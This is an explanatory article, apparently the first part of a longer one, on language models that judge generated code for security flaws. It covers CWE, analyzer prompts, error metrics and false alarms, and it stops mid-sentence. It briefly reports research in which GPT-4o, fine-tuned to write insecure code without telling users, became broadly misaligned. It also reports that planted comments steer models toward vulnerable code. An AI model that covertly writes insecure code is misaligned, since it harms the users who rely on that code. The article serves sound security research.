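# Language models as vulnerability analyzers for generated code, and the instructions that tell them what to ignore

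## What a vulnerability analyzer does and why a language model is used

A vulnerability analyzer is a language model that reads source code and judges whether it contains security flaws. The code often comes from another language model, the *generator*. The analyzer is usually a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, prompted with the code and a question about its security.

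An analyzer can answer with findings or a verdict. A *finding* is one reported flaw, with its type and its place in the code. A *verdict* classifies the whole piece of code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Some analyzers give only a verdict. For example, *GoodVibe* (2026), which presents a method for making generators write secure code by default, scores the generated code with a small model that returns 1 for unsafe code and 0 for safe code. Analyzers also raise many false alarms, so their prompts often contain *exclusions*, which are instructions not to report a named pattern, category or file. Exclusions can remove false alarms, but they can also keep the analyzer from reporting real flaws.

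### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

The Python function below looks up a user in a database by name. SQL is the language in which most programs query databases.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    cursor = db.cursor()
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The third line pastes the name between two quotation marks. For the name `alice` this works as the programmer intended. Someone who enters `x' OR 'a'='a` instead closes the quotation early, and the database receives the condition `name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. The second half always holds, so the function returns every user in the table. This is SQL injection. The repair is to send the command and the value separately:

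```python
def find_user(db, name):
    cursor = db.cursor()
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    cursor.execute(query, (name,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database treats whatever replaces it as a value, so quotation marks inside the value no longer change the command. Programmers call this a parameterized query. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry on SQL injection, recommends it and warns that escaping special characters by hand does not make an application secure.

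The number 89 identifies the entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software and hardware weakness types that the American nonprofit MITRE publishes. A flaw in a particular product gets a separate identifier, a CVE number, once it is publicly known, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

A weakness is a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". NIST, the US standards institute, collects several definitions of a vulnerability, one of which requires a weakness that "could be exploited to violate the system security policy". An analyzer that receives only the five lines of the first function has to guess whether an attacker can exploit the flaw, because those lines don't show where `name` comes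 from. If it comes from a web form, an attacker controls it and the function is vulnerable. If the function's only caller passes one of three names fixed in the program, nobody can exploit the weakness in the third line, at least until another programmer calls the function from somewhere else.

### Other ways to check code

Programmers had tools for finding such flaws long before language models. A *static analyzer* looks for flaws by fixed rules, without running the code. CodeQL, from the code-hosting company GitHub, turns source code into a database that records, among other things, how data flow through the program, then runs queries over that database. A query for SQL injection, for example, searches for a path from outside input to a database command. Static analyzers apply the same rule to millions of lines more consistently than language models do, and a developer can trace each finding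 to the rule that produced it.

Static analyzers are also limited by their rules. MITRE notes that an analyzer may fail to recognize that a program already validates its input and raise a false alarm. It may also miss SQL injection when a custom function or an outside library sends the command, especially if the library's code is not available. Missing code, such as an absent login check, is harder still to detect because there may be no suspicious line to match. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports such limits in a test of Python code from seven AI tools for 12 CWE types. CodeQL's queries found no instance of six of the types, and for three of those six no query existed. The researchers gave the remaining work to GPT-4o, prompting it to act as an expert in identifying CWEs.

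Testers can also run the program and send it hostile input. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, which is an advantage over methods that only read code. But the program has to run, and generators often produce only a single function or file. The example above is typical. To attack it, a tester would first have to supply a database, a table of users and an application that calls the function, and the way the tester built these parts would determine whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

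Human reviewers are better placed to know what the code is for, who will call it and which inputs the company already controls. MITRE lists manual source code review among the highly cost-effective ways to find SQL injection, but notes that it may not cover enough code in the time available. Reviewers now have less of that time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before they are merged into the main code. By April 2026, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining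 human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Developers later reversed or repaired changes at about the same rate as before, which is reassuring about ordinary bugs but would not reveal a security flaw that nobody had noticed yet.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports similar strain in a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Of those who answered the question, 56 percent said keeping up with the volume of review had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Most (71 percent) said their reviewing had moved toward design and intent. This shift increasingly leaves low-level security mistakes of the kind shown above to machines.

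A language model fits this gap fairly well. It can analyze a fragment that nobody can run, often infer from a function's name what a missing library does, and detect that a login check is absent. It also explains its findings in ordinary language. However, it makes assumptions about code it isn't shown, which lead to both missed flaws and false alarms. It is also unclear whether using a model relieves the reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with volume than people who did not, perhaps because developers with the heaviest load were more likely to use it.

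### Two uses of the verdict

Researchers measure a generator's *vulnerability rate*, the share of its outputs that are vulnerable, by giving it many coding tasks and running the analyzer on the answers. They report the *measured* rate, the share that the analyzer flagged, which may differ from the *true* rate, the share that is actually vulnerable. They can use the measured rate to rank generators, as in the comparison by Morkonda and colleagues, or to show whether a change to a generator or its prompt makes its code less secure.

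Part of the interest in that last question comes from alignment research, which studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o was fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., *Nature*, January 2026), reports that after training on 6,000 coding tasks with flawed answers, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on a validation set. On a selected set of questions outside coding, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. Models trained very similarly on secure code did not show this behaviour.

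The comparison depends on telling secure code from insecure code, and a language model did some of this classification. To track how quickly other models learned to write insecure code, the researchers had GPT-4o classify answers to 100 coding prompts held out of the training data, as the supplement to the *Nature* paper describes.

Other researchers change only the generator's input. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports that insecure instructions in the surrounding code made ten openly available models write vulnerable code far more often, even when the developer's request was harmless. CrowdStrike, a security company, tested whether politically sensitive words in prompts to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had a similar effect.

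Developers use the verdict as a review gate, a check that code has to go through before it is merged. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes such a tool for GitHub. It runs when a developer opens a pull request, filters its findings through customizable rules and posts the rest as comments beside the code. The prompt supplied with the tool already lists patterns to ignore. According to the announcement, the tool caught two serious flaws in Anthropic's own code before release. One would have let an outsider run commands on a machine through a web server meant only for local connections. Anthropic does not report how many flaws the tool missed or how many false alarms it raised, so the two cases show that such a gate can work, but not how often it does.

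### Four outcomes and their costs

To count errors, a researcher needs *ground truth*, the best available independent answer to whether the code is vulnerable. Comparing the analyzer's verdict with ground truth has four possible outcomes.

| | Code is vulnerable | Code is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyzer flags it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Analyzer does not flag it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

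A false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed flaw. With the letters standing for the number of cases in each cell, the usual measures are:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable code that the analyzer flags, also called sensitivity
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe code that it flags
- specificity = TN / (FP + TN), the share of safe code that it passes, equal to one minus the false positive rate
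- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged code that is vulnerable

The same measures apply to static analyzers, and a study of two of them shows why a single total can mislead. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), human reviewers labeled 1,080 pieces of Python code written by GPT-4o and found 39 percent vulnerable. Semgrep, a widely used static analyzer, flagged 40 percent, but its recall was only 0.54 and its precision 0.52. Those figures imply roughly 227 true positives, 194 missed flaws, 210 false alarms and 449 true negatives. The totals nearly matched because Semgrep raised about as many false alarms as it missed flaws. CodeQL, the other analyzer, flagged only 20 percent of the code, with a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67.

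The reviewers checked each piece of code only for the CWE type its task targeted, so code in the safe column may contain other flaws. The paper reports 61 percent agreement between CodeQL and the human labels, but CodeQL's recall and precision imply about 68 percent.

Semgrep's result would have been nearly right as a measurement, but only because its errors happened to nearly cancel out. A missed flaw lowers the measured rate and a false alarm raises it, and no single error matters much. But if the analyzer misses more flaws in one generator's code than in another's, the first generator will look safer than it is. Even when the error rates are the same for every generator, they tend to make the difference between generators look smaller, because false alarms add the most to the measured rate of the generator with the most safe code.

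At a review gate, missed flaws and false alarms do not offset each other. Each of those 194 missed flaws would reach users unless a human reviewer or a later test caught it. For each of the 210 false alarms, a developer would have to read the comment, check the code and dismiss the finding. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89 percent of the developers who answered about AI-generated review comments said they had checked whether the comments were valid, and 56 percent said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. The survey covered all kinds of comments, not only those about security.

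False alarms also make up a larger share of the findings when vulnerable code is rare. Semgrep's false positive rate in the study works out to about 32 percent. If a gate with the same recall and false positive rate checked 1,000 changes, 20 of them vulnerable, it would flag about 11 of the vulnerable changes and more than 300 safe ones, for a precision of about 3 percent. Developers who see only one real flaw in every thirty findings have good reason to stop reading them, and flaws that the analyzer caught would then get through the gate.

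## How the prompt turns code into a verdict

An analyzer's error rates depend on its prompt as well as on the model. The prompt determines what the model reads, which flaws count and what form the answer takes. A program then usually converts the answer into a verdict by a fixed rule. For the SQL injection example, a short prompt could look like this:

```
Role:      You review Python code for security flaws.
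Request:   "Write a function that looks up a user by name."
Code:      [the five lines of find_user, numbered]
Target:    Decide whether the code contains SQL injection (CWE-89).
           Assume that an attacker may control the arguments.
Evidence:  Quote the line where the flaw occurs.
Output:    JSON with the fields "line", "reason",
           "vulnerable" (yes or no) and "confidence" (0 to 1).
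```

JSON is a text format that programs can read easily. Researchers can change the rule for the verdict without running the model again, because the rule is not part of this prompt. The rule could be "vulnerable if the answer is yes and the confidence is at least 0.8".

### Role and material

The prompt usually gives the analyzer its role in one sentence. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven language models write flawed cryptographic code in Python. Its prompt gave the analyzer, GPT-4o, the role of "a security reviewer for Python cryptography code". A longer role seems to add little. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) had six models search four WordPress plugins, each with one publicly known flaw. Some prompts gave a short role and task, while others added a detailed role and a four-step procedure.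 Overall, the models found the known flaws about as often with the detailed prompts as with the short ones.

CIPHER's analyzer receives only the code, with line numbers, and a list of flaw types it may report. The prompt instructs it to ignore comments and reassuring variable names such as `secure_key`, so a generator can't improve its score by describing its code as safe. Under the paper's scoring rules, a missing security step counts as a vulnerability unless the user's request assigns that step to another part of the program. The analyzer can't apply this exception because it never receives the request. If a user asks for encryption alone because another module already checks that messages are authentic, the analyzer will probably still report missing authentication.

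Other prompts include more of the program. The prompt for *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a model trained to detect vulnerabilities, can begin with the chain of function calls that leads to the code. Neef and colleagues gave their models the whole plugin. For `find_user`, this context could reveal whether `name` comes from a web form, which the five lines don't show.

### Three definitions of the target

An open question, such as "Is this code secure?", lets the model decide what counts as secure. The model can then report any flaw it recognizes, including ones the researchers did not expect. But an answer of "safe" does not show which flaws the model considered, and its standard may differ between types of flaw. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports an extreme case. The small model Qwen3-8B judged 2,740 test programs without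 being given any examples. It flagged 99 percent of the safe programs in the SQL injection group, but in the insecure cookie group it flagged none of the safe programs and only 8 percent of the vulnerable ones. A vulnerability rate from such an analyzer would depend mostly on which tasks the researchers chose.

Neef and colleagues compared open prompts with prompts that named the type of flaw. The task in their shortest prompt was "Find vuln.", and in another it was to find anything in the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web security risks. Prompts that named the right type generally found the known flaw more often, although one model, MiniMax M2.5, did best with a general prompt. "Find vuln." led to the longest reports for half of the models, including one from Claude Opus 4.6 with 48 findings. The reports contained more than 1,600 findings in total, but the researchers checked only whether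 each report included the known flaw, so they can't tell how many of the other findings were false alarms. The comparison also somewhat favors the specific prompts, because they named the correct type in advance. A reviewer who doesn't know the type would have to run the prompt once for each candidate type, and every run could add false alarms.

A rubric for each task gives the analyzer a narrower question. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which is about defending models against hidden triggers and other attacks, describes one for code from Google's small model Gemma. The analyzer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives one security concern, an example of a secure answer and an example of an insecure one, and decides whether the new code makes a genuine attempt to address the concern. According to the prompt, a small model will probably make other security mistakes, and these do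 not count. This rubric suits an experiment on whether a generator *tries* to write secure code, but it is a poor definition of safety because an attempt can fail. Suppose `find_user` removes every double hyphen from the name, because attackers often use double hyphens to turn the rest of an SQL command into a comment. The input `x' OR 'a'='a` contains no hyphens and still returns every user, but the analyzer could classify the code as secure under this rubric.

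A rubric's quality also depends on who writes it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of research on language models as judges, describes a system for assessing repairs to faulty programs. One model drafts a rubric for each bug from its description and the correct repair, two experts revise the draft, and another model applies it. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.57 with the experts' revisions and 0.38 without them. It fell to 0.29 when a free-form rubric replaced the fixed template. These figures are for judging repairs, but they suggest that expert revision improves a rubric considerably. Revising rubrics this way would take a lot of expert time for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, and it would be nearly impossible at a review gate, where nobody knows in advance what the next change will be.

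The third option is to name one CWE and state the conditions under which it is present. In *Representation Matters* (2026), the prompt names the CWE and the operations where it occurs, such as arithmetic for integer overflow. The model then follows a checklist:

1. Find the dangerous operation.
2. Trace where its data come from.
3. Look for a check on the data before the operation.
4. Decide whether the program can get around that check.
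5. Classify the function as vulnerable or safe.

Researchers can use the same checklist for every task with that CWE and see which step produced a wrong verdict. However, the analyzer ignores every flaw outside the named type. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web application that saves an uploaded file under the name the user supplied. The task targets CWE-434, the upload of dangerous file types, but the line that saves the file also lets an attacker choose a name that places it outside the intended folder, which is CWE-22. An analyzer that checks only for CWE-434 will not report this second flaw, and its verdict would be "safe" if the application accepted only harmless file types. About 8.3 percent of the programs the researchers sampled contained flaw types not anticipated in the task.

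A more detailed definition does not help every model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) added CWE descriptions and examples of bad code to a prompt for checking security practices. GPT-4.1's recall rose by about 5 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.77 to 0.68.

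### VC-Judge

Mou and colleagues named a CWE in the analyzer's prompt for their benchmark, CoV-Eval, because each task was already linked to one. They started with 54 incomplete C and Python programs, chosen to elicit 18 types of flaw, and added 270 harder ones written by GPT-4o. A generator completes each program, and the analyzer decides whether the result contains the task's flaw type.

The benchmark also includes a test that shows why the researchers avoided a broader question. Twenty models had to decide whether programs were vulnerable and, if so, choose the type from a list of 18. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 94.6 percent for detecting vulnerable code but only 36.1 percent for naming the type. The researchers conclude that almost all models detect vulnerable code well, but about 90 percent of the programs were vulnerable, so an analyzer that answered "yes" every time would also score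 94.6 percent. Two of the models had that score, with a recall of 100 percent.

For the main task, the researchers trained their own analyzer, VC-Judge, from Meta's Llama 3 8B. About 90 percent of the 14,952 training examples came from BigVul, a public collection of vulnerable code and its repairs. Three master's students labeled the test programs by majority vote. The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with these labels. The number in brackets is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of code that the analyzer and the students classified as safe.

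| Analyzer | Original tasks | Harder tasks | Repair tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 63.4% (+34.0) | 71.3% (+37.3) | 55.8% (+36.3) |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 57.4% (+16.7) | 68.3% (+19.2) | 57.9% (+32.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.4% (−13.4) | 72.5% (0.0) | 71.7% (−8.3) |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% (−13.0) | 70.8% (−7.9) | 70.4% (+2.1) |
| VC-Judge | 78.2% (+1.4) | 74.2% (+6.3) | 77.9% (−3.8) |

Training clearly improved the Llama model. *GoodVibe* reports that training on labeled code also raised the precision of its own small analyzer without lowering recall. VC-Judge's lead over the GPT models is less certain. Mou and colleagues also tried other prompts, and when each GPT model is given its best prompt, the lead is under 2 points on every set, or about four programs at most. The percentages for the original tasks are consistent with a test set of 216 programs, which is also the number of generated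 programs the researchers labeled for training. If these are the same programs, VC-Judge's result on that set is too high.

On the harder tasks, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the students on more than a quarter of the programs, yet it rated exactly the same share of programs safe as they did because its errors again canceled out.

Changing the prompt could shift the share of tasks classified as safe far more than it shifted agreement with the students. With a direct question, the untrained Llama model classified 17 percentage points more of the original tasks as safe than the students did. With two worked examples in the prompt, it classified 35 points fewer as safe, yet agreement fell only from 57 to 50 percent. All the prompts also warned that analyzers tend to assume code is vulnerable, so this comparison cannot measure the warning's effect.

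VC-Judge usually did best when the prompt did not ask for an analysis, but this doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. That prompt also asked for "safe" or "unsafe", while the others asked for "yes" or "no", so the choice of labels could explain the difference. The other prompts also asked for the analysis after the verdict. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an analysis in that position can't affect the verdict.

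### Evidence and the complete path

CIPHER's prompt requires line numbers and an exact quotation for every finding, and the scoring program discards findings without them. A program can check whether the quoted text occurs in the code. This catches invented lines but not misinterpretations of real ones.

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) requires more evidence to call code vulnerable. Its analyzer, called a validator, is the language model GLM-5.1, which checks generated Java and C code for one named CWE at a time, out of ten. The model must identify a *taint chain*, a complete path that untrusted data take through the program. The path begins at a source, where the data enter, and ends at a sink, the operation that does the damage. Between them, it may pass through steps that move or change the data without making them harmless. In `find_user`, the source is `name`, the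 third line pastes it into the command, and `cursor.execute` is the sink. If any link is missing or vague, the prompt instructs the model to answer "safe".

The answer is a JSON object that lists the source, the intermediate steps and the sink before it gives the verdict, a confidence value and a one-sentence reason. The model therefore has to write out the path before it decides. The prompt also contains the developer's request, marked as context only, and a description of the dangerous pattern for each CWE. For SQL injection in Java, the pattern is a command built by joining strings without `PreparedStatement`, Java's tool for parameterized queries. Several further rules settle doubtful cases:

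- Gibberish, empty functions and code in the wrong language are safe.
- Only the main block of code counts. A corrected version offered afterwards does not make the answer safe.
- For CWE-502, which concerns turning stored data back into program objects, conversion into one specific type is safe. Using Java's `ObjectInputStream` without a list of allowed types is vulnerable.
- A token check is no defense. The prompt's example is a function called `isValidUrl` that always returns true.

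The version of `find_user` that removes double hyphens would count as vulnerable under the last rule, but the Gemma rubric could classify it as secure. The rules for classifying code as safe are already a form of exclusion, and they make a generator that often writes gibberish look safer than one that completes the task. The dangerous patterns can also be narrower than the CWE. The pattern for CWE-20, improper input validation, covers only outside data used as a format string, a template that controls how a program prints text.

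Requiring a path from untrusted data to a sink also limits which flaws the analyzer can report. The requirement works well for injection, where hostile data travel to a dangerous operation, but not for a password written into the source code or a missing login check, which need no such path. None of the ten CWEs in the paper is of this kind, so the limit does little harm there, but an analyzer given the same prompt at a review gate would pass code with these flaws.

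Even with these detailed rules, the results depended heavily on the model. Gadey and colleagues gave the same rules and the same 85 responses from one generator to GLM-5.1 and to a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. GLM-5.1 reported the target flaw in 80 percent of the responses and DeepSeek in all of them. On a second set, which the generator had written with additional security advice, the rates fell to 40 and 61 percent. The drop was about 40 points with either model, but their estimates of how common the flaws were differed. The researchers prefer GLM-5.1 because it is larger and more conservative, but a lower rate does not make an analyzer more accurate. Determining which model was closer would require ground truth. Two models could follow the same rules and still disagree about `find_user`. The prompt tells the analyzer to trace data from where it enters the function, so `name` could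 count as a source. But the prompt also requires the source to be untrusted, and nothing in the five lines shows that `name` is.

### From output to verdict

A yes-or-no answer needs little processing, and researchers can compare it directly with human labels. But it doesn't show how close the decision was, and they can't make the analyzer stricter without running it again. VulnLLM-R's output also names the type of vulnerability after a "yes", but the prompt allows exactly one CWE, so a second flaw in the same code goes unreported.

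A severity score rates code on a scale, such as the one CrowdStrike used from 1 to 5, and a cut-off determines whether the code counts as vulnerable or safe. Suppose 5 is the most severe, and an analyzer gives `find_user` a 4 and the parameterized version a 2. A cut-off of 3 flags only `find_user`, while a cut-off of 5 passes both. A single score can also conflate how much damage a flaw would do with how likely it is to be real. An analyzer that has no information about where `name` comes from may give a 3 as a compromise, although the flaw should get a 5 if an attacker controls `name` and a 1 if no attacker does.

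A list of findings can keep the two apart. Suppose that an analyzer returns two findings for the original function: SQL injection, with high severity and a confidence of 0.85, and the return of every column in the table, perhaps including passwords, with medium severity and a confidence of 0.60. For the parameterized version it returns only the finding about columns. If one finding at or above the cut-off makes the code vulnerable, the verdicts are:

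| Confidence cut-off | Original function | Parameterized version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| 0.8 | vulnerable | safe |
| 0.9 | safe | safe |

The code and the analyzer's answers are the same in every row. A higher cut-off can only turn "vulnerable" into "safe", so it can lower recall and the false positive rate but never raise them. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) checks generated Python code against 33 templates, one for each CWE, and gives 0.9 as an example cut-off. At that value, both versions of the function would be labelled "safe".

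CIPHER classifies code as vulnerable if the analyzer reports any finding, whatever its severity. For each finding, the output includes a category, one of 58 flaw types, a severity of low, medium or high, a confidence value, the quoted evidence and a short explanation. Manolov and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an attacker needs only one flaw. Under this rule, the vulnerability rate ranged from 56.0 percent for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Explicitly asking for secure code lowered the rate across all seven generators only slightly, from 74.2 percent to 71.7 percent.

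These rates depend heavily on what the analyzer counts as a vulnerability. About a quarter of all findings were encryption or message handling without authentication, and the prompt specifically instructs the analyzer to flag missing authentication. Many of these findings may be correct, because unauthenticated encryption is a real weakness. But the rates would probably have been much lower if the prompt had instructed the analyzer to treat authentication as the surrounding program's responsibility.

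The researchers also checked 210 of the analyzer's results by hand and report an accuracy of 85.65 percent, a precision of 86.92 percent, a recall of 85.32 percent and a kappa of 0.772. They describe the sample as 9.33 percent of the judged outputs, but that is its share of one generator's 2,250 outputs. It is 1.3 percent of all 15,750. The four figures can't all describe a choice between vulnerable and safe, because with two classes and such similar precision and recall, an accuracy of 85.65 percent allows a kappa of about 0.71 at most. The researchers may have compared flaw types instead, in which case the audit doesn't directly measure the error in the vulnerability rates.

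Manolov and colleagues argue that the analyzer's remaining errors mainly affect the absolute rates, not the comparison between generators, because the same analyzer checks all of them. This holds only if the errors are spread evenly across generators. The one recurring mistake they describe is flagging hashing functions that offered more algorithms than the user had requested, which would penalize generators that write more flexible code. It is unclear why the analyzer made this mistake, since its prompt leaves out the user's request. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o may share blind spots with the GPT models it judges.

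A confidence value is just another number that the model writes. It is *calibrated* if, for example, about 90 percent of the findings with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, and researchers can test this only against ground truth. In CIPHER, the average confidence was between 0.89 and 0.93 for every generator, although their vulnerability rates differed by up to 33 points. CIPHER is also inconsistent about the analyzer's uncertainty, which it describes variously as this average, as entropy (a measure of disagreement), and as a confidence interval obtained by resampling the generated code. The interval shows how much the rate might change with a different sample of code, not how sure the analyzer was.

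### Repeated sampling and disagreement

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove all the variation. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a language model at temperature zero to classify 200 "skills", packages that extend what an AI agent can do. Eleven verdicts changed between runs, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. Seven skills had verdicts that changed in both cases, compared with about one expected by chance. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from a few borderline cases.

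Researchers can run the analyzer several times and combine the results, as CIPHER does with a majority vote. This makes verdicts more stable, but it also strengthens whatever tendency the analyzer already has. If an analyzer flags a vulnerable function in 70 percent of independent runs, a majority of five runs will flag it about 84 percent of the time. If it flags the function in only 30 percent of runs, the majority will flag it about 16 percent of the time. Flagging the function when any of the five runs does would raise that detection rate to 83 percent, but a false alarm that appears in 30 percent of runs would also get through 83 percent of the time.

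The split between runs can also serve as a measure of uncertainty. If a share *p* of the runs flags the code, the entropy of the verdict is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

with H = 0 when all runs agree. Ten runs that split nine to one have an entropy of 0.47, and an even split has the maximum of 1. Unlike a stated confidence value, this does not rely on the model's description of its own certainty. It also helps to decide where human attention should go. Manolov and colleagues recommend that experts take the analyzer's uncertainty into account when they choose which outputs to audit.

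Lists of findings vary more between runs than single verdicts, because the type and place of each flaw have to match as well. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same scan ten times with GPT-5 mini. The runs produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared every time and 55 only once. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared the findings from five runs with the results of its own scanner. Of the findings that matched the scanner, 85 percent appeared in all five runs, compared with 14 percent of the others. This suggests that stable findings are more likely to be real, but the scanner can be wrong, and some of the unmatched findings may be flaws that it missed. Snyk also counted an unmatched finding as new if its line number changed, which makes these findings look less stable than they are.

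*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can be consistently and confidently wrong, so agreement between runs does not prove accuracy. Neef and colleagues found a clear example in one of their four plugins, which had a flaw that let an outsider plant a script in a web page through a comment. The plugin escaped the dangerous characters, then altered the escaped text in a way that made it dangerous again. Six models, each run three times with each of five prompts, produced 90 reports on this plugin, and none of them contained the flaw. According to the logs, models that examined the line concluded that the escaping made it safe. Some models may also have skipped the code because the flaw required a setting that is off by default. Repeating the analysis could not reveal either mistake, because every run missed the flaw.

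## The false alarms that exclusions are meant to remove

An analyzer without exclusions usually reports more findings than anyone can use. Many describe flaws that don't exist. Others accurately describe flaws that no attacker could exploit or that fall outside the prompt's scope. An instruction to ignore a pattern works well against some of these types of findings and poorly against others.

### Three kinds of unwanted finding

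A finding may simply make a false claim about the code. This function lists users in an order that the caller chooses:

```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"name", "joined"}

def list_users(db, column):
    if column not in SORT_COLUMNS:
        raise ValueError("unknown column")
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users ORDER BY " + column).fetchall()
```

Databases accept placeholders for values but not for column names, so the programmer inserts the column name directly into the command. The last line looks like the SQL injection in `find_user`, but the check above it allows only two column names, both harmless. An analyzer that reports SQL injection here has missed or misinterpreted the check.

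Other findings are true but harmless in their setting:

```python
def thumbnail_path(image):
    name = hashlib.md5(image).hexdigest()
    return "cache/" + name + ".png"
```

MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file. An analyzer that flags it as insecure is right, because attackers can construct two files with the same fingerprint. Here, doing so would only produce a wrong thumbnail. In a program that uses MD5 to verify software updates, the same weakness could help them pass off a malicious file as a genuine one. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) uses a similar test to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. A crash is a vulnerability if an attacker's input can cause it, but only a bug if a malformed internal configuration file causes it.

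Even an accurate finding about a dangerous flaw is unwanted if it falls outside the question. Suppose researchers ask whether this part of a web application contains SQL injection:

```python
@app.get("/invoice/<int:number>")
def invoice(number):
    row = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (number,)).fetchone()
    return dict(row)
```

The query is parameterized, so the right verdict for SQL injection is "safe". But unless the application checks elsewhere who is asking, any visitor can read other customers' invoices by changing the number in the web address. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A developer would want to know about it, but counting it in a measurement of SQL injection would make safe code look vulnerable.

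Such findings are also hard to score. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) gave models 49 snapshots of Airbnb's code, each with one confirmed flaw. In one snapshot, the flaw disclosed private messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it but reported eight findings about missing permission checks in related parts of the same service. The researchers think all eight could be genuine, though they don't report confirming them. They don't count findings that fail to match the confirmed flaw as false positives, because their ground truth contains only flaws that somebody had already reported.

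Airbnb's prompt for reviewing pull requests limits the model to reporting flaws that the change introduces, because comments about older code cause friction and undermine developers' trust in the tool.

### A manual review of 445 findings

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) shows how many false alarms a simple prompt can produce. Semgrep, which makes the static analyzer of the same name, tested two coding agents, programs that let a language model search and edit a code repository on its own. Claude Code used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Codex used OpenAI's o4-mini, both from spring 2025. The researchers had the agents look for one type of flaw at a time in eleven open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. They checked all 445 findings by hand, testing most of them in a running application.

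| Flaw type | Claude Code: real findings | Codex: real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Login bypass | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| IDOR | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Server-side request forgery (making the server contact an address the attacker chooses) | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
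| All types | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls these percentages true positive rates, but they measure precision, the share of findings that are real. The corresponding 86 and 82 percent are false discovery rates, which don't measure what share of the safe code the agents flagged.

The agents often failed to follow data from the server to the browser or through several layers of an application. They also mistook fixed data for user input and overlooked code that cleans the input. IDOR findings often looked correct until the researchers tested them. Precision varied greatly between applications. All ten of Claude Code's IDOR findings in one application were real, but none of its seven in another were.

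Some false alarms contained reasonable advice, such as parameterizing a query that was already safe. Semgrep counted these as false positives but considered them less serious. Other proposed repairs broke working code by escaping the same text twice.

The prompt may have increased the number of false alarms. In it, the researchers told the agents that someone had reported "several" vulnerabilities of the given type and asked them to find every one, although the researchers did not know whether any existed. Semgrep did not test a neutral prompt for comparison. The company also sells a competing product, but it published the full prompt and the counts for each flaw type.

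### Causes of false positives in whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, classified the causes of 5,896 false positives. The study first appeared in January 2026, and the revised version compares eleven tools:

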